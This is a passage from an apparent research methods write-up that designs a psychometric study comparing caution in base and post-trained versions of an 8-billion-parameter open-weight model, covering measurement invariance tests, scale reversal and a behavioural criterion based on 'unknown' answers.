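Existing methods are enough to properly test one trait in one pair of models. The following design tests the trait of caution in two public versions of an open-weight model with about 8 billion parameters.

The respondents would be 400 altered copies of each version. Each copy gets its own set of eight example questions and answers, which range from reckless to very careful, and both versions get the same 400 sets. The examples require no training, and base models can use them even though they often ignore instructions. Several different models should write the examples, so that one model's style doesn't create the factor. If answers to an item have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two intercepts has a standard error of about .07 with 400 copies per version, which is small enough to show a shift of .3 clearly. With 50 copies,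 the standard error is .20 and the study would probably not detect that shift.

The questionnaire would have 12 items, six of them reverse-keyed. After a pilot, the researchers should remove items on which either version averages close to 1 or 5, because averages that close to the end of the scale could cause the failure that Welzel and colleagues describe. They would also name four anchor items, two of them reverse-keyed, before collecting the data.

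The researchers would give both versions the same plain text, with the scale printed in both directions, and score each by the probability-weighted average of the digits. Reversing the scale is a better use of a fixed budget than repeating the same prompt, because repetition averages out noise but doesn't remove a preference for a position or a digit. The researchers would then test the post-trained version again with its chat template. A result that appears in only one of the two formats is better evidence about the effect of the format than about the effect of the training.

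The analysis would start by measuring the similarity of the loadings, φ, and comparing it with its value after shuffling the item labels. The comparison has to use the raw answers, before anyone recodes the reverse-keyed items. If all 12 items have loadings of the same size, six positive and six negative, shuffling gives an average φ of about .22 when the factor's sign is free to flip. After recoding, all 12 loadings are positive and equal, so every shuffle gives a φ of 1 and the baseline is useless. Even on raw answers, a φ above the shuffled baseline mainly shows that both versions treat the reverse-keyed items as reversed.

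The researchers would next run nested tests of configural, metric and scalar invariance, with thresholds for the rating categories, a factor for response bias, and correlations between the two copies that share a set of examples. They would report the difference in caution under full invariance, under partial invariance with the chosen anchors, and under alignment. If the estimates were .50, .55 and .75, they could be fairly confident about the direction of the difference but not its size. If one estimate were negative, they would have no basis for saying which version is more cautious.

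For the outside criterion, every copy would answer 100 multiple-choice questions about invented people and places, where the right option is "unknown", and 50 easy questions that have real answers. The behavioural score is the rate of "unknown" on the first set minus the rate on the second, so a copy that always picks "unknown" scores zero. The example sets must not contain such questions, or the copies could imitate the answers. The researchers would then regress this score on the questionnaire score and test whether the slope and intercept are the same in both versions. The whole study would take about 150,000 short prompts.

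| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Scalar invariance holds, and equal caution scores go with equal behaviour | The two versions differ in caution by about the estimated amount |
| A few items shift, the estimates agree in sign, and the behaviour differs in the same direction | One version is more cautious, by an uncertain amount |
| Scalar invariance holds, but caution scores don't predict behaviour in either version | The versions differ in how they describe themselves |
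| The loadings differ on most items | No comparison of caution, though the rates of "unknown" remain comparable |

A mismatch between scores and behaviour would need careful interpretation, because post-training may teach a model to answer "unknown" without making it more cautious elsewhere. Measuring a second behaviour, such as flagging a contradiction in a text, would help to show whether the caution is more general.

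*A Causal Framework for the Comparability of Latent Variables* (Sterner, Pargent and colleagues, 2024) points out that multi-group factor analysis doesn't show why invariance fails, and suggests this as one reason researchers so rarely test for it. With people, finding the cause usually takes another study and much guesswork. Some developers of language models publish versions from between the stages of post-training, so researchers could repeat the analysis after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training to see at which stage an item begins to function differently.
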